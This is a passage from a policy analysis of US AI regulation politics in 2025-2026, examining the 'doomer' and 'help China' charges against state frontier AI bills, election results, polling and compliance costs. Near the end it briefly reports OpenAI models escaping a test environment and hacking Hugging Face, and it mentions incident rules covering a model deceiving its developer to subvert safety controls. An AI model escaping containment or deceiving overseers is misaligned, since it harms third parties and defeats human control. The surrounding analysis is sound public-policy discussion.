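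In the first phase, influencers posted about family routines or personal productivity and spoke well of American AI. In the second, marketing agencies asked them to talk about China and suggested that Chinese progress in AI endangered American jobs, data privacy and national security. Some agencies reportedly offered thousands of dollars per video. The suggested scripts had creators say it was important to stay ahead of China while they cooked or looked after their children. Some posts were labeled as ads, but viewers couldn't always tell who was paying for them. Some creators refused because the focus on China made them uncomfortable.

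The reported scripts contained no attacks on a safety bill and no mention of doomers. If anything, the second phase encouraged people to be more afraid of Chinese AI. In 2023, Andreessen had treated fear of losing jobs to AI as part of the panic. Now a group that his firm helps to fund was linked to messages that raised the same fear about China.

### The reaction to Amodei in September 2026

The two charges appeared together most often in September 2026, after Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies to "pace the frontier". He wanted outside evaluators, government involvement and eventually international coordination that would include China. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, had warned that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Amodei said he agreed with him. Sam Altman then endorsed the call to slow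 down. Opponents were therefore answering people who thought AI might kill everyone, so "doomer" is a more accurate label here than it was for the people who wrote SB 53.

Trump answered that "we're leading China in AI" and "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Townhall (2026), a conservative website. Townhall added that he didn't believe the "doomsday predictions". The commentator Scott Jennings made both charges himself. He wrote on 16 September that "the same apocalyptic crowd" always moves from one issue to the next, and that it was foolish to handicap American innovation "while China speeds ahead with zero regulation". The claim about zero regulation was wrong, because China has binding rules for AI services. Jennings accepted "responsible guardrails", but didn't explain which ones would be compatible with the AI race.

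Vice President JD Vance asked why the largest companies were begging the government to regulate them and suggested that the campaign might be a "Trojan horse" to protect them from competition, according to The Dossier, a conservative newsletter. This is the bootlegger argument again, and in the newsletter's account he made neither the fear charge nor the China charge. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, blamed effective altruism. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the warnings "made up".

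The Dossier went further than any of them. It accused "AI doomers" of seeking "unilateral disarmament" and of wanting to surrender American sovereignty to "international committees and Chinese government bureaucrats". These accusations conflict, because a slowdown that both countries agreed to wouldn't be unilateral. China can catch up if America alone slows down, but Amodei didn't propose that for the later stages. The serious objection to an agreement is that China might cheat, and the newsletter didn't discuss how anyone would check.

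None of these people was talking about a state bill. Five of the eleven statements in the table below combine the two charges in some form. Only two of those concern state legislation: Sacks's remarks at Davos about state laws in general, and Vlasto's attack on Bores.

| Speaker and date | Target | State law or bill? | Fear charge | China charge | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Sacks, August 2025 | Forecasts that one AI model would dominate | No | Yes: "Doomer narratives" | No; praises competition for helping America win | Axios |
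| Leading the Future, August 2025 | AI policies it opposes, in general | Not a particular one | No | Yes | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Moffatt and Vlasto, November 2025 | RAISE Act | Yes | No | Yes | Bellan |
| Josh Vlasto, November 2025 | Alex Bores, sponsor of the RAISE Act | Yes, through its sponsor | By association with effective altruism | Yes | Weigel |
| Draft executive order, November 2025 | SB 53 and Colorado's AI law | Yes | Yes: "fear-based" | Not by name | *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* |
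| Scott Bessent, December 2025 | State AI laws in general | Yes | No | Yes | Bloomberg Law |
| David Sacks, January 2026 | State AI laws and a halt to data centers | Yes, in general | Yes: "pessimism" | Implied: "lose the AI race" | Bove |
| Jesse Hunt, early 2026 | Unnamed groups | No | No | Yes, as something they want | NOTUS |
| David Sacks, June 2026 | Federal approval of models | No | Yes: "moral panic" | Yes | Fox Business |
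| Scott Jennings, September 2026 | Calls to slow AI development | No | Yes: "apocalyptic crowd" | Yes | Townhall |
| The Dossier, September 2026 | Amodei's proposal | No | Yes: "doomers" | Yes | The Dossier |

### What happened to the laws

Congress has not passed preemption. The near-unanimous Senate vote came before most of the statements in the table, so it can't show whether they persuaded senators, who also had reasons that had little to do with frontier AI. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, said that people wanted protection from abuse. Some of Trump's allies, including Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, objected to taking power away from the states. The second attempt failed in December 2025, after months of warnings about China from the White House and Leading the Future.

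State frontier AI bills became law after SB 1047 despite opponents' warnings. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act a few weeks after Leading the Future had warned that it would open the door for China, and Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois bill a month after Sacks had warned of a "moral panic".

New York weakened its law considerably, which an opponent could call a partial victory for the message. But Hochul's stated objection was that the obligations were vague, and matching California's law also met part of the complaint about a patchwork of state laws. Companies had also won changes through ordinary negotiation. Bores told Bellan that he had removed outside audits from the bill because the industry refused to accept them.

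The executive order has had clearer effects elsewhere. The White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop a bill on AI transparency, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. His bill would have required companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems, much as the state frontier laws do. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia withdrew the bill but plans to bring it back in the next session. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). State legislators can back down because of a lawsuit or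 a call from the White House, whatever they believe about China.

By late 2026, Congress was moving away from the industry's position. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum, so that stronger state laws would remain in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Obernolte hadn't agreed to her changes and that she might go ahead without him.

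Some Republicans were also considering much stronger federal powers than any state had taken. Senator Ted Cruz was trying to revive preemption in 2025. Before the midterms, he was negotiating with Majority Leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a bill that would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, Freedom Bunker reported. That power is quite close to the approval power that Sacks had said could lose the race.

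According to Keith, Matt Schruers, the head of the CCIA, mostly cited conflicting definitions and the cost to smaller businesses at a public debate on preemption on 1 December. Fiefia replied that even a three-year ban on state rules would be "a lifetime in AI". Keith does not report either side making the fear charge or the China charge.

### The 2026 elections

In June 2026, Bores lost the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future had spent $8 million against Bores, and Public First, a rival network that supports stricter rules and has received money from Anthropic, had spent $15 million for him. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, so both men supported it. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that supports regulation, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks began.

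In November, Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate by Lau and colleagues' count. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reported that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed had won, with two of its races still undecided, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. These success rates are weak evidence about either side's arguments, because Leading the Future gave to plenty of candidates in safe seats, many of whom had hardly any record on AI. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reported, citing *Wired*, that the group lost most of its competitive races.

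The most expensive loss was in South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million there backing the Republican senator Darline Graham, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in the House with help from Public First. Leading the Future also had trouble with its allies. Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees protested. Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida with more than $2 million in advertising from the group, came out in favour of state AI rules.

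Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist for technology companies, told Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) for *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that "'Beat China' did not resonate at all in places that it really needed to". Her view is stronger evidence than a Democrat's would be, because she had no obvious reason to want the slogan to fail. But it is one lobbyist's reading of an election that her party lost almost everywhere, and the same article describes national conditions that were strongly unfavorable to Republicans.

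Voters who were angry about AI were often angry about data centers. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, cites opposition to data centers as a factor in key races, and voters passed more than 40 local measures to restrict them. Someone who votes against a data center because of her electricity bill hasn't taken a position on incident reports for frontier models. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), also lists jobs and children's use of chatbots among the concerns candidates raised, and warns that many factors drove the results.

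The AI groups had changed their plans before election day. According to HR NEWS's account of Sledge (2026), *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, the two largest networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries and then put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general elections. Sledge attributes the retreat to public hostility to data centers and to AI itself. After the vote, Hunt no longer talked about people who wanted to open the door for China. He said regulation would need 60 votes in the Senate, and therefore "a broad coalition".

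### Polls on safety, speed and China

In 2025, Gallup asked more than 3,000 American adults the question that comes closest to testing the combined argument. It ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead of China in technology. Eighty percent preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI then developed more slowly, over developing AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules.

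This is strong evidence that most Americans don't regard speed as an overriding goal, and the SCSP had no obvious interest in finding that. But the question presented slower development as the tradeoff for safety and didn't mention China. Some people who would accept a delay might refuse it if they thought China would take the lead. "Rules for AI safety and data security" also sounds agreeable, and respondents give up nothing by endorsing it, so we can't infer that 80 percent would support the RAISE Act after hearing both sides.

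The 2026 exit polls are even less specific. NDTV Profit reported that NBC found two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good. In another result, 56 percent called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). That question combined two subjects that voters may see very differently. Just before the election, HR NEWS had noted that polls didn't show AI ranking high among the issues that decided people's votes.

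To measure the message's effect, a pollster would have to describe the same bill to everyone and compare the answers of four randomly chosen groups. One group would be told that the bill's supporters are doomers, another that the bill would help China, a third both things, and a fourth neither. Election results can't separate these effects, because the voters who heard about China in 2026 also heard about electricity prices, chatbots and Donald Trump.

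## What must be true for the combined argument to hold?

Whether or not the two charges win votes, together they form an argument against a bill, and it works only if several claims are true at once. Speakers usually state one or two of them and leave the rest to the listener. In full, the argument goes like this:

1. The harms that the bill targets are very unlikely, so the bill buys little safety.
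2. The bill slows American developers.
3. Nothing slows Chinese developers as much.
4. The American lead is small enough for the delay to matter.
5. Losing the lead would be a disaster for the United States.

The first premise is the "doomer" charge without the insult, and the other four make up the China charge. Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University who favours stronger regulation, tested a version of the China charge alone in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He found that it needs three things to be true: a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, the rules cause a long enough delay to matter, and being first adds more security than hasty deployment removes.

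The need for a lasting lead is hard to reconcile with the fourth premise. America's lead must be small enough for a safety law to erase, yet durable enough, if America keeps it, to justify taking risks. Both can be true if there is a point after which nobody can catch the leader. If there is no such point and a month's delay would erase the lead, China will probably erase it some other way.

People can also easily mistake evidence for one premise as support for another. News that China is catching up supports the fourth premise, but doesn't show that American laws are the reason. Marcus, in *An open letter to David Sacks*, accepted that China was closing the gap but denied that too much regulation was the cause.

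### What each charge contributes

A bill is worth passing if its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm, or Δp × D > Δq × L + C. Here Δp is how much the bill lowers the chance of a catastrophe, and D is the damage the catastrophe would do. On the right, Δq is how much the bill raises the chance that America loses its lead, L is the loss if that happens, and C is the ordinary cost of complying.

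The "doomer" charge sets the left side near zero, and the China charge makes L enormous. But L is the same for every bill, however mild. Δq does depend on the bill, but politicians who make the China charge usually say almost nothing about it. If they only describe how terrible Chinese dominance would be, their objection applies to every possible AI rule, including rules that delay nobody. Supporters can make the same mistake by dwelling on extinction, a vast D, without asking how much a published safety plan would help prevent it.

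The charges also reinforce each other. If a bill didn't improve safety, any drawback would be a reason to reject it, so opponents wouldn't need to show that the delay was large. They need a much stronger argument if the bill does improve safety, because they then have to show that the harm from the delay outweighs that benefit.

The "doomer" argument and the China argument can be made separately, and Phillips (2026), in *Will regulating AI let China get ahead*, lists them as separate arguments against regulation. Her example of the China argument is Senator Ted Cruz's remark that he would "rather they be American killer robots and not Chinese killer robots", which, if he meant it seriously, accepts the danger. Her examples of the "doomer" argument include House Speaker Mike Johnson's "You're not all going to be dead in 10 years". Johnson may well be right, but a legislator who agrees with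 him can still worry about the harms in SB 53, whose definition of catastrophe starts at just over 50 deaths or serious injuries.

We can't infer Δq or C from a sponsor's fears, and even a calm sponsor can write a ruinous bill. Suppose a legislator wrongly believes that AI will kill everyone by 2030 and writes a bill that makes companies publish their safety plans. The bill's cost is the cost of writing and publishing those plans, which would be the same if a calmer colleague had introduced the bill.

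Leading the Future accused Alex Bores of pushing "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the AI industry, according to Common Dreams. The claim about handcuffing had some basis, because the RAISE Act still limited releases at that time. But the text of the bill shows this, and Bores's ideology has no bearing on it. A sponsor's fears are still a reason to check his estimate of the benefits, and they may indicate what he will ask for next.

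### Too ordinary to be dangerous, too powerful to lose

The first premise is in tension with the last. Andreessen described AI as "a computer program like any other", and later in the same essay as the likely "control layer for everything in the world". Alan Jacobs complained in his notes that the description changed every couple of pages. Fox Business reported that Sacks told Larry Kudlow in June 2026 that there was "very little evidence" of an imminent AI catastrophe, and also that "every month counts" in the race with China.

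If AI is an ordinary technology, a month's lead is worth roughly a month's sales. A lead of months can decide world power only if something makes it grow. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes one such mechanism as part of what it calls the "dominance doctrine". In this doctrine, AI systems take over AI research, so whoever has the best system improves fastest and the gap widens. The leader then uses the advantage to build weapons, perhaps including ones that could disable a rival's nuclear forces. The paper quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thought a lead of "mere months" could be decisive in such a period.

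People who hold the "extinction doctrine" mostly agree with this forecast. They expect AI to advance as fast and become as powerful, but they don't think anyone will be able to control it. People who hold the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to automate a great deal of work without overturning the balance of power or killing everyone. Their view strongly supports the "doomer" charge, but it removes most of the reason to worry about losing a few months' lead to China.

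A speaker who makes both charges at full strength therefore has to hold something close to the dominance doctrine. He has to accept most of what the doomers predict about AI's power but disagree with them about whether it can be controlled. That position is respectable, but it is strange for someone who holds it to call the doomers irrational.

The best reply to the complaint about inconsistency is that AI can be dangerous while under human control. An AI system could win a war, run a police state or shut down a power grid while doing exactly what its owners told it to do. Nuclear weapons changed world politics even though they have no goals. Andreessen's claim that AI is "controlled by people" is consistent with his fear of China, because he is worried about which people control it.

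This reply makes the argument consistent but somewhat weakens the first premise. A tool that can decide a conflict between countries is also dangerous if a criminal or a terrorist uses it, and the state bills cover weapons and cyberattacks as well as loss of control. Opponents can no longer say that the danger is imaginary, though they can still argue that existing law is enough or that a safety report won't stop an attack.

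The reply also depends on the owners staying in control while they hurry. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence also make the race extremely dangerous. If winning would bring a decisive military advantage, the losing side has a reason to attack before its rival wins, and the winner may lose control of what it has built. They add that the race would undermine liberal democracy.

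They also dispute the idea that America has no choice but to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. They think superintelligence is instead a "trust dilemma", in which both sides do best if both hold back, and each races only because it expects the other to. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns of war and loss of control, and counts losing the race as a third risk. An opponent of SB 53 who doesn't expect superintelligence can ignore both papers, but then needs another reason to think that months matter.

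### A halt, a licence and a duty to disclose

How much a rule slows developers depends on what kind of rule it is, and speakers often treat three kinds as one. After the 2026 midterms, Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, called for three measures that the state frontier laws do not contain: a pause in advanced AI development, a cabinet-level department that would review models, and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Landes (2026) objected in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control* that people were treating her demands as one proposal.

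| Kind of rule | What a developer must do | Example | Where delay would come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Halt** | Stop training models above a set size | The Sanders and Casar bills in Congress | The whole length of the halt |
| **Licence** | Wait for official approval before release | The "FDA for AI" that Sacks opposes | The review of each model |
| **Disclosure** | Publish safety plans and report incidents | SB 53; the amended RAISE Act | Staff time, with no waiting period |

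The China objection is strongest against a halt. If American developers stopped for six months and Chinese developers didn't, the gap would shrink by about six months, which is the whole lead on Sacks's lower estimate. The objection applies to the bills that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced. As Landes describes them, they would pause systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws, and set penalties of up to 20 years in prison. The pause would last until a federal review process was running, regardless of what China did.

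Dario Amodei himself raised this objection in 2023, when he told Congress that an American pause would only "hand over its power" to adversaries (quoted in Abiri). A year later, his company, Anthropic, judged that the amended SB 1047 would probably do more good than harm. Opposing a pause is consistent with accepting a safety law.

Licensing is a harder case. A company waiting for approval can go on training its next model, so a two-month review doesn't set research back two months each time. But a slow agency could still hold back sales and revenue, and an agency that can refuse a model can cause a much longer delay. Some proposals combine powers. Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, campaigned for an agency that could inspect labs, block releases and order a pause or a shutdown, according to Freedom Bunker. A bill called the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security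 secretary order AI products throttled, suspended or shut down. It would delay little until a secretary used that power, which is neither a licence nor a general halt.

Jared Whitley's Townhall column *Panic-Induced AI Regulations Are Backfiring* (2026), published a week after the midterms, shows how an objection to a halt can be extended to disclosure rules. Whitley put Amodei on the "doomer train" and wrote that "A U.S. slowdown, or regulatory guardrails, won't stop bad actors in China". He warned that they would keep building and celebrate as America fell behind. His objection is sound against a slowdown that only America accepts, but "or regulatory guardrails" also applies it to rules that may not slow anyone.

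Suppose OpenAI publishes a summary of its safety tests on the day it releases a model, as SB 53 allows. Both OpenAI and developers in China carry on as before. The summary won't stop bad actors in China, but it was meant to tell Americans about an American model. For the objection to apply to SB 53, Whitley would have to show that preparing such reports significantly delays releases or research. He argued that small companies can't afford "endless bureaucracy", a fair worry about some AI laws, but SB 53 exempts small companies from its main duties.

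Critics of the China argument also group different kinds of regulation together. Abiri puts licensing, compulsory testing and disclosure rules into a single premise about the cost of governance, but we could infer very little about licensing from evidence that disclosure is cheap.

### Three meanings of "helping China"

The accusation that someone is helping China can mean that their bill has that effect, that Beijing is using them, or that they want China to win. Only the first has to be true for the combined argument to hold. Leading the Future made that claim about the RAISE Act. In the same statement, reported by Newsio (2025), it said that such bills leave users "exposed to foreign influence and manipulation", which is also a claim about effects. The evidence would have to come from developers' behaviour, such as releases they delayed or research they cut or moved abroad because of the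 law. Showing that China gained ground after a law passed isn't enough, since it might have gained the same ground without the law.

Showing that Beijing is using supporters of regulation would require evidence of contact, such as money, instructions or a network of fake accounts. Similar opinions wouldn't be enough, because a foreign government can like a bill it did nothing to promote. Even proof of covert support wouldn't show that the support changed what anyone did or that the bill would help China, since governments sometimes back causes that do them no good.

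A claim about intention needs the most personal evidence, such as private messages or payments that someone knowingly accepted in return for working to weaken American AI. Jesse Hunt's remark in NOTUS about groups that want to "open the door for China" was a claim about intention. Scott Alexander, who supports safety rules, writes in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that opponents have also called supporters of such rules "traitors". He replies that people who take superintelligence seriously have a particular reason not to want dictators to get it first. Many of them also want to keep advanced chips out of China, which would be odd if they wanted to help it.

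The accusation of treachery also fits badly with the "doomer" charge, because an irrational fear of AI doesn't explain why someone would want China to win. The two charges are much more compatible if frightened people are helping China by accident, or if their fear makes them easy to manipulate.

### Many burdens, and where small steps lead

Opponents can argue that regulatory burdens accumulate and that a mild law makes a severe one more likely. This is a better argument than the claim that one disclosure law could give China the lead.

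Alexander considers the first of these points, although he thinks the current safety bills would add only about 1 percent to the cost of training. He writes that his estimate may be ten times too low and that there may be ten such rules. Ten rules that each add 1 percent would raise costs by about 10 percent. If each added 10 percent, costs would compound to 2.6 times their original level, which would matter in a close race.

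But the burdens only add up if they are separate. A company that has written a framework for California can reuse most of it in New York. The argument gets stronger if we also count laws on hiring, insurance or chatbots, and Alexander himself thinks Colorado's original law on algorithmic discrimination was a more serious threat to American competitiveness than SB 53. But fear of extinction didn't produce those laws, so the more of them opponents count, the less relevant the "doomer" charge becomes.

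The argument about small steps does make the sponsors' fears somewhat relevant. A published safety plan is unlikely to satisfy a legislator for long if he thinks AI could kill everyone. Alexander concedes that "all activists start out with small asks, then move up to larger ones". Before Illinois passed its law, he expected the next requests to be outside audits and a way to verify where chips are. Illinois has since required the audits. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Rob Wiblin, a podcaster who wants much stricter AI rules, also expects the list of measures that both parties can support to keep growing.

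Andreessen wrote in 2023 that "the slippery slope is not a fallacy, it's an inevitability". He was talking about restrictions on speech, and thought any system for banning terrible content would attract endless demands to ban more. Sacks makes a similar argument when he predicts a censorship state. According to Freedom Bunker, he expected a federal department of AI whose regulators would use their "notes" on each model to suppress what they considered misinformation. El-Sayed's agency would resemble that department, but the parts of his plan that Freedom Bunker quotes include nothing about censorship.

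The most far-reaching demands are real, and some of the people making them will soon have votes in Congress. Opponents still have to show that a disclosure law makes those demands more likely to succeed. It might, by creating an office whose staff want more to do or by producing incident reports that alarm the public. But the history so far is mixed. California and New York both ended up with milder rules than their legislatures had first passed, and Sanders's proposal for a pause did not depend on SB 53.

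Alexander argues that a mild law could also make a severe one less likely by preventing an accident, since governments overreact after disasters, as they did with aviation after the attacks of September 2001. He has no data on how often mild laws have this effect, but Andreessen and Sacks have none for the opposite claim either. If early rules do lower the chance of a panic later, someone who fears that a halt would help China has a reason to support them.

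## Would the state bills slow American developers?

The claim that regulation hands the lead to China counts against a particular bill only if that bill would slow American developers meaningfully. Opponents rarely say how much time they expect developers to lose. Jaikumar Ramaswamy's letter for a16z called SB 1047's duties "expensive and burdensome" but gave no figure. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, objected that SB 53 would take "significant time and resources", also without a figure (reprinted in California's Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2025). Scott Alexander, who supports the bills, did offer a number.

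### What compliance might cost

In November 2025, Alexander published a rough estimate on Astral Codex Ten of how much safety testing would add to the cost of training an AI model. He guessed that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test AI models for dangerous abilities, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a large company to do similar work itself, because large companies pay higher salaries. He put the cost of training GPT-6, then a future model, at $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add a thousandth at the low end of that range. Some people who work at AI companies told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1 percent of training costs. He allowed perhaps another 1 percent for the audits and chip checks that he expected to come next.

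This is a commentator's rough figure, and he doesn't say how many people he asked. It also depends heavily on the size of the training run. Two months earlier, SB 53's author had said the covered companies spent "hundreds of millions of dollars" to train their most advanced models. If a run costs $1 billion, $25 million is 2.5 percent of it. If the tenfold increase is also a fixed sum, compliance costs $250 million, or 25 percent of the run. That would be a serious burden, but it is hard to see how anyone could spend that much on complying with SB 53, since it is enough to pay 500 people $500,000 each.

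In another respect, Alexander's figure is probably too high. He attributes the full cost of testing to the laws, but the large developers were already testing their models and publishing safety frameworks before SB 53, so the law adds only what they wouldn't have spent anyway. It also lets them choose their tests, since it "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what they disclose, according to the California State Assembly analysis. For OpenAI or Anthropic, the extra cost may be mostly lawyers and people to write reports. A company that had never written a framework would have to spend more.

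The state's analysts estimated only what SB 53 would cost the state. California's Department of Justice expected to spend about $2 million a year on eight staff, and another agency expected to spend $2.5 million planning a public computing cluster that the bill also set up. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) lists a proposed $2.2 million for the same eight positions, plus $618,000 for two more at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. We can't infer a company's costs from an agency's budget, but the state evidently expected ten people to be enough to handle its share of the paperwork.

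### From money to days

To compare a cost with a lead over China, we have to convert it into time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that the computing power used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year, or roughly 0.44 percent a day. A developer that loses 1 percent of its compute is therefore set back about two days. In general, if a developer loses a share *s* of its compute and compute grows by a factor *g* each year, the delay in days is 365 × −ln(1 − *s*) / ln(*g*).

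Ramaswamy's letter cited an older Epoch figure, growth of 4.1 times a year, which makes the delays slightly longer.

| Share of compute lost | Delay if compute grows 5× a year | Delay if compute grows 4.1× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.3 days | 2.6 days |
| 2% | 4.6 days | 5.2 days |
| 10% | 24 days | 27 days |

The delay doesn't build up from one model to the next. If a law takes 1 percent of the compute for every model, each one, including the tenth, arrives about two days late.

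A mandatory waiting period, which none of the four state bills includes, would slow developers much more. If a law made every developer hold a finished model for 30 days before releasing it, users would get each model a month late, the same delay that losing about 12 percent of compute would cause. Developers' own research would be delayed less, since it could continue during the wait.

The conversion makes several assumptions:

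- **Progress follows training compute.** Better algorithms and data also matter, and a law might slow work on those by more or less than 1 percent.
- **The whole cost comes out of compute.** A company could pay for compliance from its profits or raise more money, and then it would train the same model on the same day.
- **Compute keeps growing at the same rate.** If it only doubled each year, losing 1 percent would cost about five days, because it would take longer to make up the loss.
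- **Money can replace whatever the law uses up.** This is the weakest assumption. If the few people who understand a model's risks have to spend a week on a report, the company can't get that week back by buying chips.

The last assumption matters because the staff Alexander consulted had named delay as one of the main burdens. A company's lawyers might charge very little to check a transparency report, but if they hold a release for a week while they do it, the delay is three times the one in the table's first row. SB 53 requires a report for each new or substantially modified model, so this could happen several times a year. But a competent company would write most of the report while still testing the model.

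Alexander also thinks the laws might help American developers stay ahead. SB 53 makes large developers describe how they protect unreleased model weights, and better protection against rogue AI would also make the weights harder for Chinese spies to steal. This is plausible, but the law doesn't require any particular level of security, only a description. I would put little weight on this argument without evidence that a company improved its security because of the law.

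### The patchwork

Bove reports no breakdown of David Sacks's "1,200 different AI laws". That figure is much closer to the number of state bills introduced in 2025 than to the 131 that the Computer & Communications Industry Association counted as enacted, and companies don't have to comply with bills that aren't enacted.

At most two of the 131 laws the association counted were frontier laws, California's and New York's, both signed in 2025. The rest cover many subjects. The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* describes laws on companion chatbots, deepfakes, and the use of AI in decisions about loans, jobs, health care and education. Some "AI laws" place no requirements on model developers. California's AB 979, also from 2025, requires a state cybersecurity office to write a playbook for working together on AI.

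The patchwork argument is stronger against laws on the use of AI. Colorado's original law, as Alexander describes it, required schools, hospitals and businesses that used AI for decisions to assess it every year for discrimination, tell the people affected, and let them appeal. A small company might reasonably decide not to use AI under those rules. Alexander thinks this matters for competition with China, which hopes to win by using AI in factories and public services, and that a better American model wouldn't make up for companies not using AI. But this objection to Colorado's law doesn't apply to SB 53.

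The three frontier laws differ on deadlines, audits and registration. A company could follow the strictest version everywhere. This takes some staff time, and would take more if twenty states passed versions with different definitions.

According to The New Republic, OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat it as compliant with California's requirements because it had signed the European Union's voluntary code for AI developers. The request suggests that OpenAI found the two sets of duties similar enough to satisfy with the same work. It also suggests that the company wanted to avoid duplicating that work, which is the reasonable part of the patchwork complaint.

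### Liability and vague wording

SB 1047 carried a much larger legal risk than the laws that followed. Ramaswamy pointed out that under the August 2024 draft, the attorney general could ask a court to have a model shut down or deleted. A start-up's product that ran on that model might then stop working overnight. He also expected lawyers to tell developers to list every conceivable danger in their sworn statements, which would protect the developers but make the statements useless. I find this prediction quite convincing, since companies already do the same in the risk sections of their financial filings.

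The enacted laws have no shutdown order, and their largest fines are $1 million to $3 million, but some of their wording is hard to apply. Under SB 53, as the National Law Review explains, a reportable incident can include a model using "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert safety controls. Researchers disagree about when a model's behaviour counts as deception, and a company normally has 15 days to decide. The Chamber of Progress feared that such uncertainty could push AI development "out of state or abroad". But a company that is unsure can report the incident, which would cost much less than moving its researchers to another country.

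OpenAI's most serious legal trouble in 2026 came from older laws. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November. The state alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). The attorney general, Rob Bonta, wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky practices (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, Associated Press, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI company has found.

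Florida's attorney general wants a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from continuing its work on frontier models without outside oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. That could slow OpenAI far more than a disclosure law. Florida isn't one of the three states with a frontier law. Repealing all three laws would leave both cases in place, so the laws can't be the main source of developers' legal risk. The cases also support opponents' argument, made since 2023, that existing law already covers many of the harms.

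### Start-ups below the thresholds

Ramaswamy argued that SB 1047's thresholds would soon apply to start-ups, because several companies that a16z funded had raised well over $100 million, mostly to train models, and because rapid growth in compute would push more models over any fixed threshold. The point about compute is correct. If compute grows fivefold a year, a developer using a tenth of the threshold would reach it in about 17 months.

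But his evidence that the bill was already close to covering many models was poor. He quoted the bill's threshold for fine-tuning, which was 3 × 10^25 operations spent on further training of a model that was already covered. He said at least three existing models exceeded it, namely Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1-405B and probably GPT-4. That compute was used for the models' original training, so the fine-tuning threshold didn't apply to them. He also objected that the draft covered fine-tuning however little it cost, but the final bill covered it only above $10 million.

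The enacted laws mostly avoid burdening start-ups by reserving their main duties for companies with large revenues. The Chamber of Progress missed this change in its objection to SB 53. It attacked a "$100,000,000 compute cost threshold" that the final bill doesn't contain, and it warned that safety protocols would heavily burden start-ups, though only large developers have to write them.

Start-ups could still pay indirectly, because most rent models from the large developers. If a developer's costs rose by 1 percent and it passed on all the increase, a start-up paying $100,000 a year for access would pay about $1,000 more. If the law delayed releases, getting new models later would probably hurt the start-up more than the higher price.

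### Open-weight models

Some opponents fear that if the law discourages American companies from publishing their models' weights, people who want open models will use Chinese ones. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched with more than 50 other founding members, called for a veto of SB 1047. It said the bill would burden open-source developers, leave start-ups with less access to advanced models, and make people more dependent on proprietary systems, but it didn't mention China.

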